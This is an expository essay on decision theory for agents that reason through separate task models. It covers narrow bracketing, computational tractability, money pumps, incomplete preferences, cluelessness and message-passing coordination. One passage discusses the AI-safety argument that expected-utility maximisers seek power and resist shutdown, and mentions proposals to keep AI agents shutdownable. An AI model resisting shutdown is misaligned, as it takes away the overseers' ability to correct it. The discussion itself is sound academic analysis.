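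Zhang distinguishes two ways an agent can go wrong with correlated tasks. A narrow bracketer may know how the risks are related and still optimise each task alone. An agent with *correlation neglect* adds up its income from all tasks but treats the risks as independent. In the fuel example, an agent with correlation neglect would think the two bets had a one in four chance of paying nothing and a one in four chance of paying $200. With *a* = 0.01, it would value the pair at $76 and take the $80. But correlation neglect cannot explain why people choose A and D, because those gambles are independent. An agent that has only task models may make both mistakes. To avoid them, it would have to combine its tasks and find out how their risks are related, which the separate models may not determine even if they are consistent.

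Separate decisions can also be costly without being dominated. Suppose a firm's fuel bill has an even chance of being $100 higher next year, and a $52 contract would pay $100 if it is. A cautious hedging model that evaluates the contract alone rejects it, because it loses $2 on average. But when combined with the fuel bill, the contract replaces an even chance of losing $0 or $100 with a certain loss of $52, and with *a* = 0.01 the firm would pay up to $62 for that certainty. Rejecting the contract is not dominated, since the firm does better without it if the bill doesn't rise, but the model has failed to hedge.

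Ke and Zhang describe a preference that an observer can use to detect narrow bracketing. An agent that brackets narrowly, and becomes less cautious as its gains increase, prefers to receive a given distribution of total gains from one source. For the agent whose utility is the square root of money, two independent gambles on $0 or $100 are worth $25 each, or $50 in all, while a single gamble with the same distribution of totals is worth about $73. A broad bracketer would value the two options equally. If a firm would pay to have the same risky income arrive through one department, its departments are probably evaluating risk separately.

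### The cost of considering everything together

These results suggest that an agent should choose among whole combinations. But 40 decisions with two options each have more than a trillion combinations. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) examines when an algorithm can avoid checking them all.

Camara's agent makes *n* decisions, and its options may have correlated risks. He calls the agent's behaviour *rational* if it maximises the expected value of some continuous utility function, and *tractable* if the time the agent needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. A utility function is *symmetric* if it doesn't matter which decision produces which payoff, and *additively separable* if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts. Camara proves that, for symmetric utility functions, maximising expected utility is *NP-hard*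 unless the function is additively separable. A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for all NP-complete problems, including deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent.

The proof turns a known hard problem into a set of decisions. In one of its simplest cases, a firm has to open or close each of many warehouses before receiving one of several equally likely orders. Each order has two conditions, such as "warehouse 1 is open" and "warehouse 2 is closed", and the firm can fill it if at least one is met. The firm can easily count the orders it could fill under any plan. But finding the plan that could fill the most is a version of *MAX 2-SAT*, the problem of satisfying as many two-part conditions as possible, which is NP-hard. Camara shows that a similar construction exists for any symmetric utility function in which decisions interact.

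If an agent cares only about its total income, its utility function is symmetric. Additive separability then requires every extra dollar to be worth the same, so the agent must be risk-neutral. A risk-averse agent cannot maximise expected utility in every such problem within a reasonable time, assuming P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that NP-hard problems have no quick general solution. The exponential derivation still gives an easy method for independent gambles, because the hard problems involve correlated ones.

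Camara concludes that tractable, symmetric agents that maximise expected utility behave as narrow bracketers. Narrow bracketing can be rational in this sense and still lead to the dominated choices above, because Camara's utility functions can treat a dollar from one task and a dollar from another as different goods. The agent that gave up $22 maximises the expected value of √*x*₁ + √*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are its payoffs from the two tasks. Its choices are consistent with that function, and they are wasteful only if the agent, or its owner, can spend money from either task on the same things. Whether its behaviour is coherent therefore depends on how one describes the outcomes, as with the late deliveries that the firm valued differently in different contexts.

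### Decisions that interact a little

Most of a firm's decisions are not interchangeable, and some interactions between them are easy to handle. Suppose a firm has to choose one of five ports and then make 20 yes-or-no decisions about packaging, insurance and so on. The best answer to each depends on the port but not on the other 19 decisions. There are more than five million combinations, but the firm can find the best answers for each port and then compare the ports, which takes only 200 small evaluations.

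Camara calls methods of this type *dynamic choice bracketing*. The agent works through its decisions in order. For each one, it keeps a provisional answer for every relevant outcome of the few decisions it still has to make. Whether this works depends on a network with a point for each decision and a link between every two decisions that interact. The network's *Hadwiger number* is the largest number of points, all linked to one another, that can remain after deleting points or merging linked ones. Camara proves that maximising expected utility is tractable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions and, under a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, intractable otherwise.

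In the port example, merging points never leaves more than two that are all linked to each other, so the problem is easy. A ring of interacting decisions is also easy because it shrinks to a triangle, so its Hadwiger number is three however long it is. A ring of overlapping probability models, by contrast, can hide a conflict. If a cautious agent cares about its total income, each decision interacts with every other, and the Hadwiger number equals the number of decisions. Limiting how many others each decision interacts with is not enough to keep the problem easy. Even if every decision interacts with only three others, the Hadwiger number of a large network can grow much faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions, because merging points also combines their links.

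### A choice among three virtues

An agent that cannot find the best combination might settle for one that is nearly as good. Camara asks whether it can do so and still be consistent with expected utility. His *trilemma* is that, for many objectives, no rule for choosing has all of the following properties:

- it is tractable;
- it maximises the expected value of some utility function, which need not be the agent's real objective;
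- it guarantees a fixed share of the best possible payoff, however many decisions there are.

Any two are possible together. The result depends on a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP and covers objectives such as the square root of total income.

The proof uses a problem like this one, with 100 decisions and 102 equally likely cases. In each decision, the agent can choose a "shared" option, which pays $1 in cases 101 and 102, or an "own" option, which pays $1 in a single case unique to that decision. The shared option is twice as likely to pay, so an agent that makes each decision separately always takes it. It then receives $100 in two cases and nothing in the other 100. Its real objective is the square root of its total payoff, which has an expected value of 20/102, or about 0.20. If it always took the own option, it would receive $1 in each of 100 cases, for an expected value of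 about 0.98. With 10,000 decisions, choosing separately would achieve only about 2% of the best value.

An agent could maximise another utility function that allows for interactions between decisions. But its choices will be tractable only if the function includes relatively few interactions. The agent will then treat a large group of decisions separately, and the same problem arises within that group.

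A *greedy* rule does much better. The agent makes its first decision as if all later payoffs were zero, makes the second given the first, and so on. In the example, the agent takes the shared option once, then takes the own option in the other 99 decisions because another shared option would only add to an existing payoff. This gives an expected value of 0.99, the best possible. Camara proves that the greedy rule always achieves at least half the best value if more income is never worse and the benefit of extra income falls as income rises. The rule is inconsistent with expected utility because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones.

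### Whether incoherence is a defect

The trilemma is a serious objection to treating every departure from expected utility as a mistake. For the objectives it covers, Camara shows how to improve on any tractable rule that is consistent with expected utility. The agent computes what that rule and the greedy rule would each choose, then takes whichever choice is better by its real objective. The new rule never does worse than the consistent one, and it guarantees at least half the best possible value. An observer would call the agent irrational, because the utility function it seems to maximise changes with the options on offer. But if the agent switched to a consistent rule, it could lose most of the value it gets by its real objective.

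The greedy rule can also make dominated choices, and the trilemma does not show that such choices are acceptable. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the square root of its total income and uses this rule for the two tasks in the earlier table. It takes the sure $26 and then the gamble on $300 or $400, so it loses the same $22 as the narrow bracketer, yet it achieves 97% of the best possible expected value. The agent that took the shared option 100 times achieved only about 20% of the best value, although its combination was not dominated, because no other combination offered any chance of receiving $100. Whether a combination is dominated is therefore a poor guide to how good it is, and an engineer who wants to improve an agent should also measure the size of its losses.

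A dominated combination is a defect because the agent could easily have found the better one. The $22 loss involves only two decisions. An agent with 1,000 tasks could look for similar losses by checking whether each pair of decisions has a better alternative. This would miss improvements that require changing three or more decisions at once, but checking the roughly 500,000 pairs takes little computing time. In the experiment by Fallucchi and Kaufmann, workers only had to add 15 to 15 and $2 to the payment on offer, so the difficulty of the calculation cannot excuse narrow bracketing there. According to Zhang, Ellis and Freeman suggest that people may bracket narrowly because they don't know how to do otherwise or don't realise how much they could gain.

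Camara's results also concern the hardest cases of problems that can grow without limit. They apply to rules that must work for every set of options, whereas an agent can always memorise the best answer to a particular problem. In a later letter about this work, Camara argues that tractability in the computer scientist's sense should be a central concern in the study of human behaviour, but acknowledges that this is not obvious. For a given firm, much depends on the number of decisions. Twenty decisions with two options each have about a million combinations, and a computer can compare them all if the firm has a model of how the decisions' payoffs are related. If such a firm chooses a dominated combination, it is probably because nobody built that model.

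## Choices made one after another, and what exploitability proves

An agent that makes several choices at once can end up with a dominated combination. When it makes them one after another, each choice also affects which options come next. A series of trades can then cost the agent money even if each trade is an improvement under the model the agent is using at the time.

### A cycle from three sound comparisons

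The firm's three models each compared a different pair of supply contracts, and they ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. Suppose the three features of each contract have the following dollar values.

| Contract | Low price | Volume follows demand | Terms follow rival's price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600 | $0 | $100 | $700 |
| B | $300 | $500 | $0 | $800 |
| C | $100 | $300 | $500 | $900 |

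The purchasing model compares A with B on price alone and values A at $300 more than B. The pricing model compares B with C on volume alone and values B at $200 more than C. The hedging model compares C with A on the terms alone and values C at $400 more than A. Each model is accurate about the feature it covers.

A supplier can run a money pump on a firm that starts with C:

1. The supplier offers B for a fee of $150. The pricing model values the change at $200, so the firm accepts.
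2. The supplier offers A for $250. The purchasing model values the change at $300, so the firm accepts.
3. The supplier offers C for $350. The hedging model values the change at $400, so the firm accepts.

The firm has its original contract back and is $750 poorer. The supplier can repeat the offers and could charge almost $900 per round, because the changes are worth $200, $300 and $400 under the three models. If the firm used the totals in the last column for every comparison, the same changes would be worth −$100, −$100 and $200, which add up to zero. Any single set of values gives zero for a round trip, because the round trip adds and subtracts each contract's value once.

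### What stops the pump

The firm can protect itself by remembering or by looking ahead. The table shows the outcome in each case if the supplier makes the same three offers.

| Defence | Final contract | Fees paid | Total value minus fees | What the firm has to represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | $750 | $150 | The present offer |
| Record of contracts held | A | $400 | $300 | Past contracts and fees |
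| Record of options given up | B | $150 | $650 | Those options and how each compares with the present offer |
| Foresight | B | $150 | $650 | Later offers and its own later choices |
| One valuation for every comparison | C | $0 | $900 | All three features of every contract |

A firm that records its contracts can refuse to buy back one it has already held, so it rejects the third offer. If it refuses any contract it ranks below one it gave up, it rejects the second offer, A, because it gave up C in the first trade and the hedging model ranks C above A. To follow this second rule, the firm must consult the hedging model when making a purchasing decision.

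A firm with foresight works backwards from the third offer, which it would accept if it held A. Accepting A in the second offer would therefore lead to C and another $600 in fees. The pricing model ranks B above that outcome, so the firm would reject the second offer. It can then expect to keep B if it accepts the first offer, and B is worth the $150 according to the pricing model. To reason this way, the firm has to predict both the later offers and which of its models it will use for each.

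Foresight can also cause a loss. In a money pump that Gustafsson describes, the agent pays at the beginning. Suppose the firm holds A. If it pays the supplier $10, the supplier will make no further offers. Otherwise, the supplier will offer B for free and, if the firm refuses, C for free. The firm predicts that it would accept C at the end because it ranks C above A. Refusing B would therefore leave it with C, and it ranks B above C, so it would accept B. Since it ranks A above B, it pays the $10 to keep A, which it could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer. A firm that considered one offer at a time would refuse to pay, refuse B and get C for free.

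### Options that no model compares

Separate models may also fail to rank two options. Suppose the firm can afford either a backup supplier or a customer survey, but not both. Its purchasing model ranks suppliers and its pricing model ranks surveys, but no model compares the two. If the firm were indifferent between them, a $100 discount on the survey would make it prefer the survey. If it still has no preference after the discount, its preferences are *incomplete*. Elliott Thornley (2023) calls this a *preferential gap* in *There are no coherence theorems*.

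A preferential gap makes another money pump possible. Suppose the firm has the backup supplier. It has no preference between the supplier and the survey, so it might swap the supplier for the survey. It also has no preference between the survey and the same supplier with a $100 fee, so it might swap again. It would then have paid $100 for the supplier it had at the start. Philosophers call this kind of pump *non-forcing* because the agent's preferences allow each trade without requiring it.

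An agent can avoid this pump by refusing to trade without a positive reason. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. If one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms, the committee will keep whichever topping it has, but will accept a pizza with both. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options.

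The firm's three models could act as a committee, each vetoing any swap to a contract that is worse on its own feature. This would stop the pump, but it would also block every free swap, because every swap between A, B and C makes some feature worse. If the committee started with A, it would keep A, although C is worth $200 more in total.

Wentworth later withdrew the claim that a committee like this wastes nothing. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine that John and David must share a pizza and value three toppings as follows.

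| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose that on half of all evenings they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, which John vetoes. On the other evenings they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, which David vetoes. David's average is 2 and John's is 1.5. If both agree in advance to give up these vetoes, they will have anchovy and pepperoni half the time each, and David's average will rise to 2.5 and John's to 2. They will eat anchovy as often as before, but they will have pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni.

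If they started with anchovy on two thirds of evenings, David would give up his veto on only a random half of those evenings, to keep the amount of anchovy the same. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with preferential gaps have an incentive to make such agreements until their preferences are complete, apart from gaps that a utility function can treat as indifference. They acknowledge that the argument assumes both parties expect the same offers. The argument also assumes that the parties are far-sighted when they sign the agreement but short-sighted when they trade. For the firm, someone would have to predict how often each kind of offer will arrive, which no single task model covers.

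In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the argument covers only one way to choose with incomplete preferences, vetoing any trade that lowers one of the utility functions. An agent could instead accept trades between options it cannot rank and remember what it gave up. Starting with mushroom, it could take anchovy and later pepperoni, ending up with something it prefers to mushroom without having completed its preferences. This policy seems reasonable for a firm with a single owner, but John would have less reason to accept it, since he might be left with anchovy.

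### Whether avoiding losses requires expected utility

Part of this dispute is about a common argument in AI safety. Its premises are that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to make dominated choices, and that sufficiently advanced agents will not make such choices. Its conclusion is that sufficiently advanced agents will maximise expected utility, which many writers expect to make them seek power and resist shutdown.

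Thornley argues that no theorem supports the first assumption. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. One of these, *completeness*, rules out preferential gaps. Neither their theorem nor Savage's concerns dominated choices. The Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding dominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete preferences, as do Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms.

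The remaining money pumps are those for completeness itself. Under Thornley's policy for avoiding them (third row of the table above), an agent never chooses an option it ranks below one it turned down. The firm that gave up the backup supplier for the survey would refuse to pay a $100 fee to take the supplier back. Thornley shows that the policy never requires an agent to choose against its preferences if the agent knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards and has transitive strict preferences (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z).

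In the proof, the agent turns down X and then chooses between Y and Z. A far-sighted agent would turn down X only if at least one of these was not worse than X. Suppose Y is worse than X, so the policy requires Z. If the agent preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity it would also prefer X to Z. Both options would then be worse than X, so the agent would not have turned X down. The preferences in the contract cycle are not transitive, so the proof does not cover them.

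The inference from avoiding sure losses to maximising expected utility needs the kind of theorem that Thornley says does not exist. This is true even if one objects that his definition of "coherence theorem" is too narrow, since other theorems do connect sure losses with some kind of consistency. An agent with task models needs little to follow his policy in the supplier example. The purchasing model can already compare the supplier with and without the fee, so the firm only has to record that it once gave up the cheaper deal.

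Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves similar results for more cases. His agents do not need transitive preferences, but their preferences must never form a cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, defends this weaker condition, called Suzumura consistency. The firm's contract cycle violates it. Agents that satisfy the condition and know for certain what each option leads to are safe from pumps that force each trade, even if they consider only the present offer.

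To avoid non-forcing pumps as well, Petersen's agents use a rule he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. An agent picks a currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan strictly beat at an earlier stage. Without uncertainty, an agent that follows the rule never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have had. This holds whether it makes a new plan at every step or reasons backwards from the end. Under uncertainty, backward reasoning still guarantees this, and replanning does too if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

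An agent that follows such a rule might gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that cannot rank hay and water and sets off towards one of them. Its destination is then predictable, but both plans were permissible when it chose. If options appear that the agent had never considered, its preferences may become partly complete, and Petersen proves a limit on how far this can go. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule only moves the problem to the first step. This objection does not affect the proof that the agent avoids dominated outcomes. But it matters for proposals such as Thornley's (2024) in *The Shutdown Problem*, to train AI agents with incomplete preferences so that people can still shut them down, because these proposals require the preferences to stay incomplete.

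### Setting aside what one is clueless about

An agent may also be unable to rank two options because it cannot predict their consequences. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) represent this uncertainty with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. One option is determinately better than another if its expected value is at least as high under every distribution in the set and higher under at least one. If each option has the higher expected value under some distribution, the agent is clueless about which is better.

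In the main example, a donor chooses between the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving lives might increase the population and help deplete natural resources.

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Critically ill child | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
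| Malaria | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The probability that resources run out is 0.3 after the wish donation and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 after the malaria donation. The wish donation has an expected value of 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. The malaria donation has one between −60 and 15, so the donor is clueless about which is better overall. Many people would still want to save the child from malaria and ignore effects that nobody can predict. Kollin and colleagues call this *bracketing* and offer two theories of it:

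- *Bottom-up bracketing* considers beneficiaries one at a time. It sets aside everyone for whom the agent is clueless about which option is better, then compares the totals for the rest.
- *Top-down bracketing* looks for groups of beneficiaries for whom one option is determinately better, or the two are equally good. It keeps only groups that would lose this property if anyone else joined. It ranks one option above the other if that option is better for at least one of these groups and worse for none.

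The published numbers do not quite produce the intended result. The malaria donation is worth between −70 and 5 to future people, and the wish donation is worth exactly 5 to them. By the paper's definition, the wish donation is determinately better for them, and neither theory recommends the malaria donation. The example works if the range starts at 0.2 instead of 0.3. The malaria donation is then worth between −70 and 20 to future people, so the donor is clueless about the effects on them. Both theories set those effects aside and recommend the malaria donation, which is worth 10 to the two children together, compared with 1 for the wish donation.

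Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can disagree when effects on different people offset each other. Suppose a donor has two options. The first gives 1 to Ann and 10 to either Bob or Carol, depending on an event whose probability is completely unknown. The second gives nothing to Ann and 20 to whichever of Bob and Carol the first would leave out. The second option always gives more in total, 20 rather than 11. But the donor is clueless about which option is better for Bob and which is better for Carol, so bottom-up bracketing sets them both aside and chooses the first option for Ann's sake. Top-down bracketing considers all three people together and chooses the second, which is why Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing. Bottom-up bracketing makes a mistake similar to narrow bracketing of gambles, because it judges each part separately.

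Both theories can produce cycles. In the following example, the probability of event E could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 if E happens | Person 2 if E does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The agent is clueless about whether X or Y is better for person 2, so both theories rank X above Y based on person 1 alone. They rank Y above Z for the same reason. But Z is better than X for person 2 in either case, and better for the two people together, so both theories rank Z above X. As with the contracts, different comparisons are based on different considerations.

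The money pump in which the firm paid $10 to keep A works here too. An agent that starts with X and reasons backwards will trade it for a slightly worse version of X to avoid ending up with Y. To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues first rule out any plan that would at some point lead to a determinately worse result than another feasible plan, counting everyone. This rules out trading for the slightly worse version of X, because the agent could refuse it and eventually take Z. It also rules out keeping X to the end. The agent can still take Y, or wait and take Z. Top-down bracketing ranks Y above Z, so the agent takes Y and loses nothing.

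The rule chooses Y even though top-down bracketing ranks the slightly worse version of X above Y. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they think determinate comparisons should take priority. They are less confident about cases where the agent could gather information that would change whom it sets aside. The remedy would also be hard for an agent with task models to use, because the first step is to compare every plan's effects on all beneficiaries under the whole credal set.

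### Forecasts that conflict with later forecasts

An agent can also suffer a sure loss if its current forecast differs from the average of the forecasts it expects to make later. Suppose the firm's purchasing model gives a 0.7 probability of high demand next month. Next week the firm will receive a market report and switch to its pricing model, which will give 0.6 if the report is good and 0.3 if it is bad. The firm considers both reports equally likely, so its later forecasts average 0.45.

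Reason and colleagues describe how an outsider can profit from this difference, using an argument that goes back to the philosophers Paul Teller and David Lewis. In this example there are three trades, each at the firm's own price:

1. Today, the outsider sells the firm a bet that pays $1 if demand is high, for 70 cents.
2. Also today, the outsider buys a contract from the firm for 45 cents. Next week the firm must pay the outsider whatever price it then puts on the bet.
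3. Next week, the outsider buys the same bet from the firm at that price.

Next week's two payments cancel each other out, and so do the two bets once the firm knows the level of demand. The firm has lost 25 cents whatever the report contains and whatever happens to demand.

The outsider could take any amount by raising the stakes, so Reason and colleagues add a limit. The agent starts with a wealth of 1 and must always be able to pay the most it could owe on everything it has sold. Let D be the *total variation distance* between the current forecast and the average later forecast, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. At stake *s*, the agent has 1 − *s*D left after today's trades and may owe up to *s*. The largest possible stake is therefore 1/(1 + D), and the sure loss is

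D/(1 + D).

In the example, D = 0.25, so the stake is 0.8 and the firm loses 0.2, a fifth of its wealth. Reason and colleagues prove that no other set of such trades can guarantee a larger loss. Even if D = 1, the largest possible value, the agent loses only half its wealth.

If the firm knows today how it will use the report, it has a reason to reconsider one of its models before the report arrives. The argument does not show which forecast is wrong. The purchasing model may be too optimistic about demand, or the pricing model too pessimistic.

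### From a sure loss to a fault

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected to arguments of this kind on the grounds that two bets can each be acceptable without being acceptable together. The agent that gave a claim and its negation probabilities of 0.51 each may refuse the bet on the negation once it has paid 51 cents for the bet on the claim. Similarly, the firm that has already paid $400 in fees does not have to treat the third contract offer as if it were the first.

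Schick's objection shows that an agent's separate prices do not by themselves guarantee that it will lose money. The objection is less helpful to an agent with separate task models, because nothing in such an agent evaluates the whole package. An agent that refuses will also now pay less than 49 cents for the bet on the negation, although it has learned nothing about whether the claim is true. If the stakes were large, this could reflect caution about risk, but for a $1 bet it looks more like the agent is correcting a mistaken probability.

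One can also object, often correctly, that there is no one to exploit the agent, or that the agent will stop trading when it notices a pattern. The firm with a record of its contracts stops before it completes the first cycle, although it has paid $400 by then. An agent that refuses every offer can't be exploited, but it also misses good trades, so being safe from exploitation doesn't prove good judgement.

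Defenders of the inference reply that a sure loss reveals a fault even if nobody collects the money. For beliefs, the fault can be shown without a bookmaker. If forecasts are scored by squared error, assigning 0.51 to both the claim and its negation gives a total error of 0.5002 whether or not the claim is true. Assigning 0.5 to each gives 0.5, so the original forecasts are certain to do worse. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, explain that de Finetti argued from both bets and squared error, and that the two arguments lead to the same concept of coherence. They also give conditions under which other scoring rules can replace squared error.

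For preferences, the fault appears when the firm has to choose from all three contracts at once. Whichever it takes, one of its models implies that it should pay to switch to another. In reply to a similar objection, Kollin and colleagues argue that a cycle only calls for a different rule of choice. For example, the firm could reject a contract only if another contract beats both it and everything it beats. This rule would permit A, B or C and rule out a version of A with an extra fee. It gives the firm a way to choose, but leaves open whether the firm should value volume in one comparison and ignore it in the next.

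The firm can also suffer this loss when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose the pricing, purchasing and hedging departments take turns reviewing the supply contract, and each change costs $100 in legal fees. The pricing department replaces C with B, the purchasing department replaces B with A, and the hedging department replaces A with C. After three reviews, the firm has spent $300 and has the same contract it started with.

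Reason and colleagues give an example from machine learning in which a model is used to choose which data to collect next. Several formulas for the value of new data are equivalent if the model's current forecasts agree with its expected later forecasts. With an approximate model whose forecasts did not agree in this way, one standard formula led to worse data choices than picking at random, while another did almost as well as exact calculation. But in a larger test with eight approximate models, the degree of incoherence did not predict how much worse the results were when the choice changed. That depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

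## Coordinating separate models

An agent with separate task models can avoid many sure losses and dominated choices if the models exchange a few numbers before it acts, such as probabilities for the variables they share or prices for the resources their tasks share. How much agreement this guarantees depends on what the models exchange and how they overlap.

### Messages about shared variables

*Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* (Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter, 1988) presents the standard method for probabilities. The method arranges the models in a *junction tree*, in which any variable that two models share also appears in every model on the path between them. Neighbouring models then send each other *messages* about only their shared variables.

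Without the hedging model, the firm has a junction tree with two models, purchasing and pricing, which share only demand. In both, demand has a 0.9 probability of moving in the opposite direction to the price. Suppose the firm learns that the fuel price will go up next week. Lepar and Shenoy (2013), in *A Comparison of Lauritzen-Spiegelhalter, Hugin, and Shenoy-Shafer Architectures for Computing Marginals*, give rules for a version of the method known as Hugin, which work as follows here:

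1. The purchasing model sets its entries for a falling fuel price to zero. This leaves 0.05 for rising demand and 0.45 for falling demand.
2. It sends these two numbers to the pricing model.
3. The link between the models stores the last distribution of demand they agreed on, which was 0.5 and 0.5. Dividing the new numbers by the old ones gives ratios of 0.1 and 0.9.
4. The pricing model multiplies its entries for rising demand by 0.1 and its entries for falling demand by 0.9, then rescales them to add up to 1.

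| Demand | Rival's price | Before | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Up | Down | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Down | Up | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| Down | Down | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.09 |

The pricing model now puts the probability that the rival's price will rise at 0.82. The firm would have obtained the same probability from a joint distribution built from the two tables. Without the message, the firm would have priced a $1 bet on falling demand at 90 cents in purchasing and 50 cents in pricing, so an outsider could have bought the bet at 50 cents and sold it back at 90.

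The division in step 3 keeps the same news from being counted twice. Suppose the firm next learns that the rival's price will go down. The pricing model's remaining entries are 0.09 for rising demand and 0.09 for falling demand, so it gives them equal probability. If it sent these numbers without dividing them by the stored ones, the purchasing model would still give falling demand a probability of 0.9, because it would apply the fuel news a second time. With the division, both models give rising and falling demand equal probability.

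In a larger tree, messages travel inward to one chosen model and then back out, so each link carries one message in each direction. Every model then has its exact marginal of the full joint distribution given all the evidence, without the need to compute that distribution. A chain of 29 pair models over 30 binary variables needs 56 messages of two numbers each.

Lepar and Shenoy also describe a version, called Shenoy-Shafer, that needs no division. Each model leaves its original table unchanged and stores messages separately. To send a message to one neighbour, it combines its table with the messages from all its other neighbours. In their experiments, this version needed less computation on average than Hugin. It also suits an agent whose task models should stay intact, because new evidence never overwrites them.

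*Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) applies message passing to the diagnosis of heart disease in newborn babies. The network has 20 variables, so its full joint distribution would have about a billion entries, but the largest table in its junction tree has only 216. When an electrocardiogram report suggests a thickened heart muscle, the model that contains the report sends two numbers to its neighbour. After message passing finishes, the probability of one defect has risen from 22% to 64%.

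Message passing makes the models agree, but it can't correct errors in the tables they start with. In a test on 168 babies, a version of the network that was still learning from cases made the right diagnosis 110 times, compared with 132 for a simple decision algorithm. A fully trained version later did about as well as the algorithm.

### Why loops are expensive

The firm has no junction tree if it keeps the hedging model. If it arranges the models in the order purchasing, pricing, hedging, the fuel price appears in the first and last models but not in the middle one, so messages about it cannot pass between them. Any other order leaves a similar gap. (A pattern of overlap has a junction tree exactly when it is acyclic in the sense of Vorob'ev's theorem.) The firm can fix this by adding the missing variable to the middle model, but that model then covers all three variables and has become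 a global world model.

The firm must also decide what the merged model should contain if the three tables conflict. A common method is to multiply the tables and rescale the result. If each table gives its pair a 0.9 probability of moving in opposite directions, the merged model gives each pair a probability of about 0.66. The merged model is coherent, but it differs from all three of the original tables.

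Larger loops need less merging relative to their size. A ring of 30 two-valued variables can be divided into 28 overlapping models of three variables each, with 224 table entries in total. But a 30-by-30 grid of such variables, each linked to its neighbours, requires at least one merged model with 31 variables and more than two billion entries. Each two-valued variable added to a model doubles the size of its table. A network's *treewidth* is one less than the number of variables in its largest merged model, when the models are chosen to make that number as small as possible.

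Finding the best arrangement is hard, though Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that good approximate methods can handle very large networks. They warn that the merged models can become too large when one unknown quantity influences many others. In a firm, that quantity might be the state of the economy.

A cleverer exact method is unlikely to remove the difficulty. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that no class of networks of two-valued variables with unlimited treewidth allows exact answers in time polynomial in the treewidth. According to *New Limits of Treewidth-based tractability in Optimization* (2018), the original proof relies on a stronger form of P ≠ NP and on a hypothesis about the grids contained in large networks. The result concerns the hardest tables for each network; if all the variables were independent, the probabilities would be easy to compute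 whatever the treewidth.

An agent can avoid merging by passing messages around the loops until they stop changing. F. P. Kelly suggested something similar in the published discussion of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's paper, and researchers now call the method *loopy belief propagation*. According to *Sufficient conditions for convergence of Loopy Belief Propagation* (Mooij, 2012), the messages may never settle, and if they do, nobody knows whether the answers are close to correct.

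In simulations reported in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (2013), the answers were surprisingly accurate whenever the messages settled. When the messages did not settle, the probabilities sometimes swung back and forth with little relation to the correct values. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022) proposes a modified method that introduces the links between variables gradually, which often gave accurate results where the ordinary method failed to settle.

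Models can remain incoherent after their messages settle, as the firm's three models do. All three give every variable an even chance of going up, so every ratio of new to old is 1 and the messages settle at once. The 0.9 probabilities in their tables therefore don't change, and an outsider can still take at least 70 cents with one $1 bet on each pair.

### Prices for shared resources

Tasks can compete for the same money, time or equipment even when their models of the world are consistent with each other. A single price for a resource prevents the inconsistent exchange rates discussed earlier, but someone still has to find a price at which the tasks together use exactly what is available.

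Suppose two tasks share 10 hours of a driver's time. With *x* hours, the first produces a value of 60*x* − 3*x*² dollars and the second 40*x* − 2*x*². Planned separately, each would use all 10 hours. A coordinator can instead set a price *p* per hour, with each task's *x* chosen to maximise that task's value minus *px*. This gives (60 − *p*)/6 hours for the first task and (40 − *p*)/4 for the second. The coordinator raises the price if the total is more than 10 hours and lowers it if the total is less.

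| Price per hour | First task | Second task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 8 hours | 7 hours | 15 hours |
| $36 | 4 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| $24 | 6 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours |

At $24 an hour, the two tasks use exactly the 10 hours available and produce $252 and $128, or $380 in total. Splitting the time equally would produce $375. No other division can produce more than $380, because each task's hours maximise its value minus the $24 hourly charge, and the total charge is $240 however the 10 hours are divided. The coordinator needs to know only how many hours each task would use at each price, not the formulas.

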